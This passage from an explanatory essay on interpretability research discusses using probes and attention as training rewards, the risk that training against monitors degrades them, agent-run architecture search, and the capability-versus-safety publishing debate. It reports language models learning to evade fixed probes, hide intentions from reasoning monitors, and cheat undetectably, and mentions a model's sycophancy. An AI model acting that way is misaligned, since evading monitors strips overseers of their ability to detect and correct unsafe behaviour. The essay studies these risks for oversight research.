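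### How much the hallucination rate fell

The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which prevented later errors, and 13 came from repairing individual claims. In this test, the software used the reward probes to choose among 32 candidate replies for each flagged claim.

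When the team left the corrections out of the answer as the model generated it, the reduction was 31 per cent. The original Gemma did about as well without reinforcement learning when it had the same monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections. Much of the 58 per cent reduction therefore comes from using probes as monitors while the model runs. The probes also work as rewards, but they contribute less in that role than the 58 per cent figure suggests.

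The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become vaguer. Nine of ten general benchmark scores changed by at most one point. The tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, so Goodfire's claim of "no degradation on standard benchmarks" is slightly overstated.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. Labeling the probes' training data with Gemini is an additional cost, but a developer pays it only once. Goodfire's summary gives a lower figure of roughly $2,500 for a run of about 360 steps, so the saving is clearly large but its exact size is uncertain.

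The team also tried a grader that requires almost no extra resources, asking Gemma to score its own replies from 1 to 10. When used to choose among 256 candidates, the probes had a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than Gemma's scores. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations provide a better ranking of the replies than its verbal scores. However, the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma scored its replies without that training. A fairer comparison would be with a small grader that reads only the text and is trained on the same labels.

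Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools that had produced the training labels. If it consistently labels some false claims as true, the probes could learn that error and the evaluation would count the error as a success. The team checked many labels by hand to reduce this risk.

### Attention as a guide for reasoning models

In maths, the final answer is easy to check, but the reward does not show which of several hundred tokens led to that answer. GRPO gives them all the same advantage. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to give some tokens more credit than others.

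They took two measurements. In heads that mostly attend to nearby tokens, they computed how far back each token t looks:

distance(t) = Σ A(t,s) × min(t − s, 10), summed over all tokens s up to t,

where A(t,s) is the attention weight from t to s. A token that gives 0.9 of its attention to its neighbour and 0.1 to a token 50 places back has a distance of 1.9. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the distance is 7.3. High values tend to occur where a new phrase or step begins. In heads that look far back, the team measured how much attention each token receives from tokens 10 to 100 places later. They call tokens with high values anchors, and these often contain a definition or an intermediate result.

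To test whether anchors matter, the team replaced single tokens in solutions to 70 maths problems and let the model continue. In 87 per cent of trials, replacing a high-attention token changed the rest of the solution more than replacing a low-attention one.

During training, the team multiplied the advantage of selected tokens by 1.5. In the example with four attempts, a selected token in the correct answer would have an advantage of 2.60 instead of 1.73. The most successful version selects anchors. If an anchor depends mostly on its neighbours, this version moves part of its extra credit to the token that introduced the step. Fast attention software does not store attention weights, so the team ran each finished answer once more through a separate copy of the model to get them. The table shows results for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, and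 average results across five maths benchmarks.

| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown, 4-billion-parameter model (%) | Maths average, 8-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 52.6 | 39.4 |
| Random tokens | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Tokens where the model was uncertain | 57.7 | 40.1 |
| Start of a phrase or step | 59.9 | 41.3 |
| Anchors | 60.4 | 42.1 |
| Anchors, sharing credit with the start of the step | 63.1 | 43.2 |

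The largest gain in these experiments was 10.5 points on Countdown. Rewarding tokens by the model's uncertainty about the next token achieves about half of that gain, and this uncertainty can be calculated from the output probabilities without looking inside the model. On maths, the uncertainty method gave only 0.7 of the 3.8 points gained. When the team instead gave extra credit to the tokens with the lowest anchor scores, the maths average fell to 33.1, which is good evidence that the measurement identifies something useful. But the models were small, and the answers in both columns were at most about 1,000 tokens long. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the smaller model's maths average rose by 2.5 points.

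FlowTracer, from *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), follows attention from the prompt to the final answer and gives more credit to tokens along the route. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes a proposal to use activations in intermediate layers to measure how widely a model explores during training. Researchers usually measure exploration by the model's uncertainty about the next token, which makes exploring seem to conflict with exploiting what already works. The proposal suggests that training could encourage both.

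These methods change how a model learns from an answer or searches for one. Rewarding the internal pattern itself is riskier. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) adds a reward for a visual model's attention to the relevant part of an image, computed from just two heads in layer 22, chosen because their attention correlated best with accuracy. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) scores attention and hidden states directly. With Li and colleagues' method, a wrong answer still gets no reward, whatever the attention looks like. But if the attention pattern itself is rewarded, a model might learn to produce the pattern without reasoning any better.

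### The objection to training on internal signals

The objection can be written as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A measure that developers use in training may stop tracking what they wanted to measure.
2. Developers want interpretability as an independent test of whether a model is safe.
3. Using interpretability in training may therefore make it less useful as a test.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In the number game that Ward and colleagues studied, penalising the model for cheating that a monitor could detect led it to cheat in a way the monitor missed. Hu and colleagues similarly report that too much training against a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions. Thomas McGrath accepts in his essay for Goodfire that the simplest ways of training against a probe teach the model to evade the probe.

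Training a model against a measure can make the measure misleading even when the training works. Suppose a model gives 100 dishonest answers on a test set and a probe detects 90 of them. After training against the probe, the model gives 20 dishonest answers and the probe detects 2. The probe now misses 18 dishonest answers instead of 10, and a developer who relied on it would think dishonesty had fallen by 98 per cent when it had fallen by 80 per cent.

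The second premise comes from the difficulty of testing a model that might behave well only because it has learned what its testers want to see. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that interpretability should work like a test set, which researchers keep out of training so that a model cannot do well on it just by having learned the answers. He said developers should align a model with ordinary training methods and then use interpretability to check the result.

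Amodei concluded that developers of production models should be very hesitant to train directly on features or circuits, since this destroys the independence of the signal. He also concluded that they should avoid consulting the interpretability test too often during one production run. If they change the training each time the test reveals a problem, information about the test gradually leaks into the model, though much more slowly than if they trained on it directly.

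The conclusion is plausible, but the severity of the loss depends on how far the damage spreads. Developers can reasonably train on a probe if doing so spoils only that probe and leaves their other tools intact. If training makes the model's internals harder to read in general, however, they could lose their best way to find a dangerous tendency that the model doesn't show in its behaviour. The 2026 post *goodfire and training on interpretability* warns that pressure on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it, but leaves open whether Goodfire's proposal to select parts of a gradient would have the same effect.

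### Does freezing solve the problem?

"Frozen" has two meanings in this debate. Goodfire freezes the whole model that the probes read. In other experiments, researchers freeze only the probe, which reads the model as it trains. This gives the model much more opportunity to evade the probe.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tested the second arrangement. They took language models that complied with harmful requests and trained them with this loss for each token and probe:

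max(0, 1 + z) + a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

Here z is the probe's score, which is positive when the probe detects harm. The first term is zero when z is −1 or lower. The gradient passes through the probe into the model, so it specifies exactly which changes in the activations would lower the score. Reinforcement learning provides less information because it finds high-scoring answers by trial and error.

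The models quickly evaded fixed probes. Their activations moved to the side that the probe classified as harmless, but their answers remained harmful. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much less common, and the models they selected kept at least 95 per cent of their performance on general benchmarks. The training could also produce strange answers. When asked how to make a bomb, one of the trained models took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

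In these experiments, new probes trained after constant updating could detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes trained on the original models. Constant updating might have damaged interpretability more than a fixed probe would, because an updated probe follows the concept wherever it moves and the model could evade it only by making the concept unreadable.

This is encouraging, but training a new probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour. Developers have them for harmful requests but may not have them for a dangerous tendency that nobody has noticed, which is where an independent test would be most valuable.

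Goodfire's arrangement blocks the most direct form of evasion because the student can influence the frozen copy's activations only through what it writes. The student could still learn to write false claims that the probes score highly, as it could with any imperfect grader. Requiring replies to be legible and relevant limits this but doesn't rule it out. Prasad and colleagues say that learning the behaviour was easier for their student than evading the probes, and they accept that more training could change this.

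### Do probes still work on the trained model?

Goodfire also tested its reward probes on the trained model's own activations. Using the probes to choose among replies worked about as well as it did with the frozen copy's activations, so developers don't have to keep both models in memory after training. McGrath adds that the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

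However, the comparison used a single training run, and Goodfire calls it "only a first data point". The probes that detect hallucinations also kept working, but they are a weaker test of the objection because the reward did not include their scores. They missed about 40 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations, and 12 to 15 per cent of the claims they flagged were not hallucinations.

Results from other laboratories are mixed. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reviews a study in which a probe trained beforehand remained largely reliable after its score was used as a training signal, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. In another study, by Nabi, reinforcement learning preserved the information that the probe detects but rotated its direction in the activations. A new probe was as accurate as the old one had been, but the old one could become less reliable because it still reads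 the original direction.

The same review describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues with models that had learned to cheat at programming. New probes trained on examples of cheating in code could still separate cheating from honest solutions, but new probes for deception in general did much worse. This is a problem for the proposed use in safety testing, because testing for unknown dangers requires probes that generalise. Goodfire's result concerns one familiar kind of error, so it doesn't show whether a general deception detector would still work after the same training.

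### Separate tools for training and testing

If some loss is unavoidable, developers could use one set of tools for training and reserve another for testing. McGrath argues that the two jobs suit different tools. Training tools have to use little compute because they run at every step, so he suggests sparse autoencoders or methods that decompose the model's weights. The final test can be slow because developers run it only once, before release. For that test he suggests AI agents that carry out long investigations and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

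The proposal works only if the second tool detects what the first one misses. In the earlier example, the probe missed 18 dishonest answers after training. A second tool that misses 10 per cent of dishonest answers, regardless of what the probe does, would catch about 16 of them. A tool that has the same blind spots as the probe, and misses 80 per cent of what the probe misses, would catch only about 4. High average accuracy on ordinary examples would not distinguish between these two cases, because training has favoured the examples that the probe misses.

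McGrath acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote, where he writes that the most successful interpretability tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how models represent information. If a model learned to compute something in a way that violates this assumption, all of these tools could miss it. He is more optimistic about activation oracles and other interpreter models because they can express more complicated relationships. They may share fewer blind spots with a linear probe, but that is a prediction, and he describes all the proposed solutions as "currently hypothetical".

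Researchers could test the prediction by giving a model a known fault, training against one tool until that tool no longer detects the fault, and then measuring how often the reserved tool still does. They would also have to follow Amodei's advice about repeated use, because the reserved tool gradually becomes another training tool if developers change the training after a failed final test and then rerun the test.

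### What companies have said

Goodfire has been the most direct about wanting to use interpretability throughout training, and it says it will invest in research on keeping the tests valid. McGrath also writes that any solution would need extensive testing before developers used it in a frontier training run. The company now advertises a platform called Silico, which customers can use to find undesired behaviour in their models and make targeted changes.

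No major developer appears to have announced that it rewards a frontier model for its internal activations. Amodei's warning applies to official, high-stakes production models, so it doesn't rule out experiments on smaller ones. Those experiments could show which interpretability tools still work after this kind of training, before a company decides whether to use the method on a model it plans to release.

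## How much credit mechanistic understanding deserves

A company that pays for interpretability research could spend the same money on trial and error, so the credit a finding deserves depends on what engineers would have achieved without it. In several cases they would probably have found the improvement anyway, but a finding that only speeds up an improvement can still be valuable.

A simple model shows when. If each trial costs c and a fraction p of ideas work, finding one that works costs c/p on average. A diagnosis that costs d and raises the fraction to q saves

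c/p − c/q − d.

Mechanistic understanding is worth most when each trial takes a lot of compute. Suppose a trial takes 6 GPU-hours and one idea in 50 works, so finding one that works takes 300 GPU-hours on average. A diagnosis that raises the success rate to one in five reduces this to 30. The 270 GPU-hours saved may be worth less than the researcher's time. If a trial takes 6,000 GPU-hours, the same diagnosis saves 270,000.

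The table lists the main cases, from the strongest grade of use to the weakest. The last column gives a reason to think engineers could have managed without the finding.

| Case | Grade of use | Evidence of influence | Scale reached | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GateRQ | Working component | Replacing the gate gave worse results in all 36 comparisons | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in tests | The gate was already part of the model, so nobody had to discover it |
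| Probes as rewards | Working component | Probes ranked replies better than the model's own scores did | 12 billion parameters | A small grader that reads only the text might do as well |
| Preventative steering | Working component | Unwanted traits weakened as steering increased | 14 billion parameters | A sentence in the prompt often does nearly as well |
| StreamingLLM | Diagnosis | Keeping four initial tokens repaired the fault | 70 billion parameters; NVIDIA and Intel software | Another group reached a similar method through theory |
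| DuoAttention | Diagnosis | Two of its designers had studied retrieval heads | 70 billion parameters | An optimiser chose the heads without any account of what they do |
| Registers | Diagnosis | Researchers found the outliers first, and registers removed them | Default in a 2026 vision design | An extra token is simple enough to find by trial |
| Running-sum loss | Diagnosis | Only the successful model represented the sums well | Two layers | Running sums are part of ordinary long multiplication |
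| H3 | Inspiration, close to diagnosis | Its designers cite the work on induction heads | 2.7 billion parameters | Test scores exposed the weakness without a look inside |
| FoNE | Inspiration | The same researchers had found the number features | 38 million parameters | Engineers already encoded coordinates with sines and cosines |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrids | Indirect inspiration | Designers cite work on recall | Qwen3.5 | The delta rule dates from 1960 |
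| Engram | Inspiration at most | Its designers cite a study of early layers | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Phrase tables are older than transformers |
| Learned softmax term | Unclear | OpenAI's model card cites work on sinks | 117 billion parameters | The idea follows from the softmax formula |
| Gate on attention output | Mostly explanation after the fact | The team measured sinks after finding the best gate | Qwen3-Next | The team tried over 30 variants |

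Most of the strong grades go to methods that engineers add to a finished model or use in fine-tuning. Findings that may have affected how developers pretrain large language models have had an influence that is weaker or harder to establish. Registers are the main exception, because a diagnosis changed how people train vision models from the start. One possible reason is that developers planning an expensive pretraining run want a lower loss in trials, and will adopt a change that achieves this whether or not anyone can explain it.

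### What citations and surveys show

Individual cases can mislead if people remember mainly the successes. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) instead measured the influence of interpretability research across natural language processing. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at the field's two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. Their "interpretability and analysis" category is much broader than mechanistic interpretability, because it includes any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally.

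Most citations to these papers came from outside the category. But researchers often cite a paper only as background, so the team also examined the titles and abstracts of 556 papers. The search engine Semantic Scholar had labeled 456 of them as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of those from outside interpretability proposed new methods. The remaining 100 were the 50 most-cited papers inside the category and the 50 most-cited outside it. Interpretability work had strongly influenced 22 of the 50 outside. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the most influential research acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

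The new methods are good evidence against the claim that such research never leads to improvements. They are weaker evidence for mechanistic interpretability, since some of them reduce bias and cite datasets of stereotypes, which don't require looking inside a model. The study also left out machine-learning conferences and blog posts, where much of the mechanistic work appears. And a method labeled as strongly influenced by such research might still have been developed without it.

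The team asked about this more directly in a survey with 138 respondents, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability. Most respondents agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than the others, perhaps because they know the average paper and outsiders know only the best ones. Respondents rated it least important for engineering large language models, where 31 per cent said it was not important. Only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research, so the survey tells us little about what happens inside companies.

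No later study appears to have repeated the citation count. The closest newer figure comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. Orgad and colleagues, including Mosbach, report that at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough for 21.8 per cent of submissions. That share is high for a workshop on actionability, but it measures reviewers' opinions of new papers, not whether engineers later used them.

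### Potts's reply to the sceptics

Christopher Potts, a co-author of the study of how models use their depth, thinks sceptics are unfair to complain that interpretability has not led to improvements. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists successes including H3, registers and a 2013 case in which Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining an image classifier to find one with state-of-the-art accuracy. He also argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, even if the analysis is informal and relies partly on intuition.

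The list shows that interpretability can help, although some cases deserve more credit than others. The second reply depends on a very broad definition of interpretability. If plotting a loss curve and guessing what went wrong counts, then almost every improvement in AI depends on interpretability, and the sceptics would have no reason to disagree. They doubt that specialised methods, such as tracing circuits or training sparse autoencoders, give engineers anything that loss curves and test scores do not. Potts partly accepts this, since he urges the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement and to "book some more concrete wins".

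### The argument from scale

Some sceptics accept that understanding can improve a model today but expect the improvement to disappear as models grow. They rely on Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton's argument runs as follows:

1. Computation keeps getting much cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed.
2. They therefore build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps in the short term.
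3. These programs eventually stop improving, partly because the added knowledge makes them too complicated to benefit from more computation.
4. General methods based on search and learning keep improving with computation and overtake them.

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If the pattern also holds for language models, engineers may gain little by building in a mechanism that a small model learned, because a larger model could learn that mechanism, or a better one, without help.

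This conclusion also assumes that designs drawn from interpretability count as built-in human knowledge. Sutton's main examples are researchers who made programs work the way they thought their own minds worked. A circuit found in a trained network is different because learning produced it. But Sutton also warns against building in discoveries of any kind, because he wants systems that can make discoveries themselves. FoNE is a plausible target of that warning, since it fixes the decimal structure of numbers in advance. A gate on an attention head is a much less plausible target, since it gives the network another option and the network learns during training when to use it.

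Language models are also an awkward example for the argument. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) suggests that they succeed because of the scale of human data as well as computation. It quotes Sutton as saying in 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

In the 2023 forum dispute about H3, one participant made a stronger claim. He wrote that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that as far as he knew, none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted with scaling. The 2013 image classifier is a counterexample to the first part if Potts describes it correctly. The second part was more defensible at the time, but it now needs qualification. Large models contain learned softmax terms, gates on attention, lookup tables for phrases,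 and fixed-state layers whose designers used recall tests, though interpretability's contribution to each is indirect or uncertain. None of the large models in the table uses H3 itself.

When someone asked the forum for exceptions to Sutton's rule other than attention, a commenter listed residual connections, layer normalisation and better ways of encoding position. Potts independently uses position encodings to argue against the sceptics. Researchers studied what was wrong with the original encodings, which marked each token's absolute position, and developed ones that work on very long texts. Potts argues that scaling up the old encodings would not have been enough. Both sides therefore accept that some structural improvements still help as models scale up. Potts attributes this one to interpretability "in a broad sense", so again it is unclear how much the specialised methods contributed.

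McGrath, replying to Sutton on behalf of Goodfire, writes that intentional design means guiding training, not writing networks by hand or hard-wiring human preconceptions. The guidance could come from a language model that follows a written constitution and decides what the network should learn from each example. Goodfire would then be using more computation for training, which is what Sutton recommends.

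McGrath is right that choosing what a model learns is different from prescribing how it computes. More computation can't determine whether a developer wants a model to have a pirate accent, so people have to supply that preference. But the choice depends on features that people or models can label. If larger models increasingly use concepts that nobody has labelled, this guidance will miss more of what they learn. McGrath expects a "dramatically better return to scale" but gives no measurements. Goodfire could test this by applying the same method to models of several sizes and checking whether the benefit grows or shrinks with size.

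### Automated search by AI agents

Search, one of the two general methods Sutton favours, can also design networks. In neural architecture search, a program tries many combinations of parts from a human-written menu and keeps the ones that score best. A 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, reports that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, saw this as the main competitor to design based on understanding. Olah added in a comment that principled design seemed much less effective and would need a lot of progress to compete. The best success he could name was a study of checkerboard patterns in generated images, which did more to make models behave as intended than to raise benchmark scores.

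AI agents have since made it possible to search without a fixed set of options. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system in which language models propose a new linear-attention layer, write the code, train it and analyse the result. The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, averaging under 6 GPU-hours each. Of about 150 designs then tested at 340 million parameters, 105 beat the existing ones.

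The team trained five of these designs at 1.3 billion parameters. On average, the best scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet (the plain delta-rule layer), while Mamba2 scored only 0.34 points higher. These differences are small enough that chance may have contributed. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet, which it was designed to improve on. All five new designs also trained more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 40 per cent more memory.

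Other systems have produced similar results. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) reports 1,162 agent-made designs with up to 350 million parameters. The best designs beat GPT-2, Mamba2 and other known architectures on six of nine benchmarks.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each briefed on a different scientific field. Over 80 rounds, the agents developed a layer that adds a single vector to the matrix memory of Gated DeltaNet-2, the successor to Gated DeltaNet. At 1.3 billion parameters and equal training compute, the new layer scored higher on average in every category tested. The gain was 1.9 points on common-sense questions, 0.9 on finding information in real documents and only 0.4 on finding items hidden in long artificial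 texts.

These searches mostly don't use internal analysis. ASI-ARCH's analyser receives test scores and training curves and compares each design with its close relatives. The agents in *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) can receive earlier designs' code, training logs and test results. Liu and colleagues gave their agents scores for language modelling, common sense and retrieval, and none of the 16 briefings was on interpretability. One version of their layer predicted text better but retrieved information worse. From these scores alone, an agent inferred that the two memories were correcting errors in the wrong order, and reversing the order produced the final design.

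The searches do, however, draw on earlier research. Xu and colleagues gave ASI-ARCH a library drawn from about 100 papers on linear attention. When they asked a language model to trace the origin of each design idea, it attributed 51.7 per cent to this literature, 38.2 per cent to the system's own experiments and 10.1 per cent to original thinking. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was 6.6 per cent. Published research may include ideas from interpretability, so agents could benefit from such findings without examining a network themselves.

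Relying on familiar ideas also limits agents. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that their proposals are often biased towards a narrow set of patterns from their training data. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) found that language models' designs improve quickly and then level off, but that conventional search starting from that point improves them further. Analysis of model internals might help agents get past such a plateau by showing them something not in the literature.

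Understanding can also improve a search by suggesting what to measure. When Liu and colleagues rewarded their agents only for predicting text, the best design did better on one of two language-modelling tests but worse on the other, and worse at common sense and retrieval. The induction circuit contributed to the development of fixed-state layers mainly by providing a test. Agents that run thousands of experiments will depend heavily on the right tests, so this indirect contribution could become more valuable as searches become easier to run.

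The results so far come from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, which are cheap to train many times. Search is much less practical for faults that appear only in very large models.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Prompting and fine-tuning are the usual alternatives to interpretability methods for changing how a finished model behaves. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, as showing that both often steer language models better. They argue that researchers should routinely check whether an interpretability method beats these baselines, works across settings and random seeds, and leaves other abilities intact.

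AxBench is strong evidence against assuming that access to a model's internals gives better control over its output. But it doesn't show that a prompt could replace a change to the attention layer or the cache. Internal measurements have also sometimes beaten simple alternatives, as with the gate in GateRQ and the use of attention to assign credit in maths training.

Engineers also solve serious problems without interpretability. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. Potts notes that people detected this from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit. Potts writes that if he were responsible for judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term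 investment.

### An experiment that could establish credit

Nobody can rerun the history of H3, but researchers can use AI agents to run new research projects many times under controlled conditions. Liu and colleagues did this to test how a research team should be organised. They removed one feature of the team at a time, keeping the agents, the number of rounds and the training budget per design the same. The best design scored 1.04 on their combined measure of improvement with the complete team and 0.54 without the scientific briefings.

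A similar experiment could test interpretability:

1. Choose a new architecture whose internals nobody has analysed in print, so that the agents cannot already know the findings.
2. Give every team the same total compute. Some teams may examine activations and ablate parts of their trained models, with the cost deducted from their budget. Others see only scores and training logs.
3. Give a third group equally detailed reports about the internals of an unrelated model. If these teams do as well as those with accurate information, the benefit comes from having more ideas to consider and not from understanding.
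4. Train each team's best design at several larger sizes, and evaluate it on tests that no team has seen.

Each condition would need many runs. Liu and colleagues report one search per condition, so luck may explain part of the difference between 1.04 and 0.54. If the best score had a standard deviation of 0.3 across runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 0.42. Ten runs per condition would reduce that standard error to 0.13.

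The result would apply only to agents using current interpretability tools, and human researchers might use the same tools better or worse, but it would put a number on how much credit understanding deserves. If teams without internal access needed three times as much compute as teams with it to find an equally good design, understanding would have saved two-thirds of the compute. Repeating the experiment with larger models would also test the argument from scale, which implies that this advantage should shrink as models grow.

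## The dual-use argument about capabilities and safety

Evidence that understanding saves developers a lot of compute would worry some safety researchers. They fear that interpretability will help companies build dangerous AI sooner than it helps anyone control it. A capability externality is a gain in capabilities that results from safety research. People who worry about these externalities want differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general version of this idea in 2002. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many powers could build weapons.

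### The argument and where it came from

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Understanding how models work gives people ideas for making them more capable.
2. Developers adopt these ideas.
3. They do so faster than safety researchers put the same understanding to use.
4. Faster progress in capabilities raises the risk of catastrophe.
5. Researchers should therefore withhold some interpretability work, or narrow what they study.

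The conclusion also requires that secrecy slows developers down more than it slows safety researchers.

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, gave an early version of this argument. He supported interpretability research and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that it would find serious capability improvements before it made a real difference to safety, and that researchers would have to start working in private before then. He suggested a network spanning several organisations, in which members would share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also wrote that openly published capabilities research was a much bigger problem than interpretability.

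In an April 2023 post, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that researchers should decide case by case whether to publish a finding, by weighing how much it would help safety against how much it would help capabilities. Chan later said they wrote the post partly because of H3, an attention substitute whose designers drew on the work on induction heads. People concerned about AI safety had been discussing H3 on Twitter as a capability advance that came from interpretability.

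A forum post from later that year, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), focused the dispute on H3. It described the worry as mostly theoretical until then and H3 as a real example, because interpretability had inspired the design and it could handle longer texts than transformers. Chan replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. He argued that so few such advances last that each new case is weak evidence, but the rare one that lasts could have a very large effect.

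### Has interpretability raised capabilities?

In another forum discussion in 2023, a critic of the first premise asked for one substantial advance in state-of-the-art models that depended decisively on research into their internals. He thought such research had produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". Someone cited Hyena, the successor to H3, but at that point Hyena had only shown promise for handling longer contexts, and no leading model used it.

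Since then, StreamingLLM has gone into widely used software, registers have become a default in one design for vision models, and large language models have come to include parts whose designers cite interpretability research. "Pretty much zero" is therefore too strong, at least if efficiency counts. However, there is still no well-documented case of a finding about internals giving a leading language model a large capability gain that its developers would otherwise have missed.

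Most of the cases graded earlier made models more efficient or more capable, and only preventative steering and Goodfire's probes mainly targeted harmful or false output. This does not show that interpretability helps capabilities more than safety, because the cases are all engineering uses. They leave out other benefits, such as a company deciding not to release a model after an audit finds a dangerous tendency.

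The same critic proposed settling such questions by measurement. Researchers would record a model's general accuracy and its score on a safety task, such as detecting planted hidden triggers, before and after an intervention. If only the safety score rises, the work has no externality. This is a sensible test for a finished method, and researchers testing preventative steering similarly measured both exam scores and unwanted traits. But it would miss an externality like H3, because describing an induction head does not change any model's score, and the gain came later, when other people designed a new architecture.

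One forum commenter argued that interpretability has had few effects on capabilities because it does not yet work well enough to have them. He would expect large capability gains if researchers could read the procedure inside AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, well enough to rewrite it by hand as ordinary code. He thought the ability to align a network and the ability to improve it both grow roughly in proportion to how well people understand it. If he is right, the lack of harm so far is weak evidence about what will happen when interpretability starts to work, and researchers cannot expect to find many deep insights that help only safety.

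### Would developers use what they learn?

The second premise is doubtful if developers mostly improve models by trying changes and keeping the ones that work. Evidence that they do includes the trials that led Qwen's team to its attention gate and the survey responses that Mosbach and colleagues collected on engineering large language models.

A reply to Soares gives a reason to expect this to change. Experiments become more expensive as models grow, so developers may look elsewhere for ideas, and interpretability is an obvious source. The earlier cost comparison between diagnosis and trial and error leads to the same prediction.

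Several large AI companies have their own interpretability teams and can use those teams' findings even if they are never published. It therefore matters whether the teams are under pressure to produce findings that help the rest of the company improve its models. Participants in the 2023 discussion disagreed about whether Anthropic's team was. One suspected subtle pressure, because people want to do work that their colleagues find exciting. Others thought the team chose its own directions. Nobody offered evidence from inside the company.

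### How the number of researchers affects the verdict

Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, and both sides have used this fact to defend opposite conclusions about the third premise. One commenter concluded that publishing interpretability research helps safety progress relative to capabilities, because it adds a lot to safety, the smaller field, and very little to capabilities. Another concluded that publishing is harmful, because most of the people who might use a finding will use it for capabilities.

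A small model shows how each could be right. Suppose dangerous AI is 60 months away, and reliable methods for controlling it are 72 months away, so there will be 12 months of exposure. If a finding brings capabilities forward by c months and safety by s months, the exposure becomes

12 + c − s.

Publishing then helps if it brings safety forward by more months (s) than it brings capabilities forward (c). The pseudonymous commenter 1a3orn, replying to Soares, imagined that good interpretability tools might bring capabilities forward by six months over five years, and still preferred a world with the tools. With c = 6, the exposure falls from 12 months to 9 if the tools bring safety forward by 9 months, but rises to 14 if they bring it forward by only 4.

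The effect of the number of researchers on c and s depends on the finding. Suppose a tool makes each user 10 per cent more productive for 24 months. If half of 300 safety researchers use it, safety gains 24 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.2 months. If 1 per cent of 10,000 capabilities researchers use it, capabilities gain 24 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.024 months. Similar numbers of researchers use it in each field (150 and 100), but the smaller field gains 50 times as much. In this case, publishing is good for relative progress.

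An idea that helps an entire field once someone has worked out how to apply it is different. If each of N researchers independently has a chance p of finding the application, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at one in 10,000, the chance is 63 per cent for 10,000 capabilities researchers and 3 per cent for 300 safety researchers. The table multiplies these chances by what the application is worth to each field. The first row assumes six months for both fields, and each later row changes one of the first row's assumptions.

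| Assumption | Expected gain for capabilities (months) | Expected gain for safety (months) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance per researcher, same value to both fields | 3.79 | 0.18 | Withhold |
| Each safety researcher is 100 times as likely to find an application | 3.79 | 5.71 | Publish |
| The application is worth only 0.2 months to capabilities | 0.13 | 0.18 | Publish |
| AI agents make both groups 100 times as large | 6.00 | 5.70 | Withhold, narrowly |

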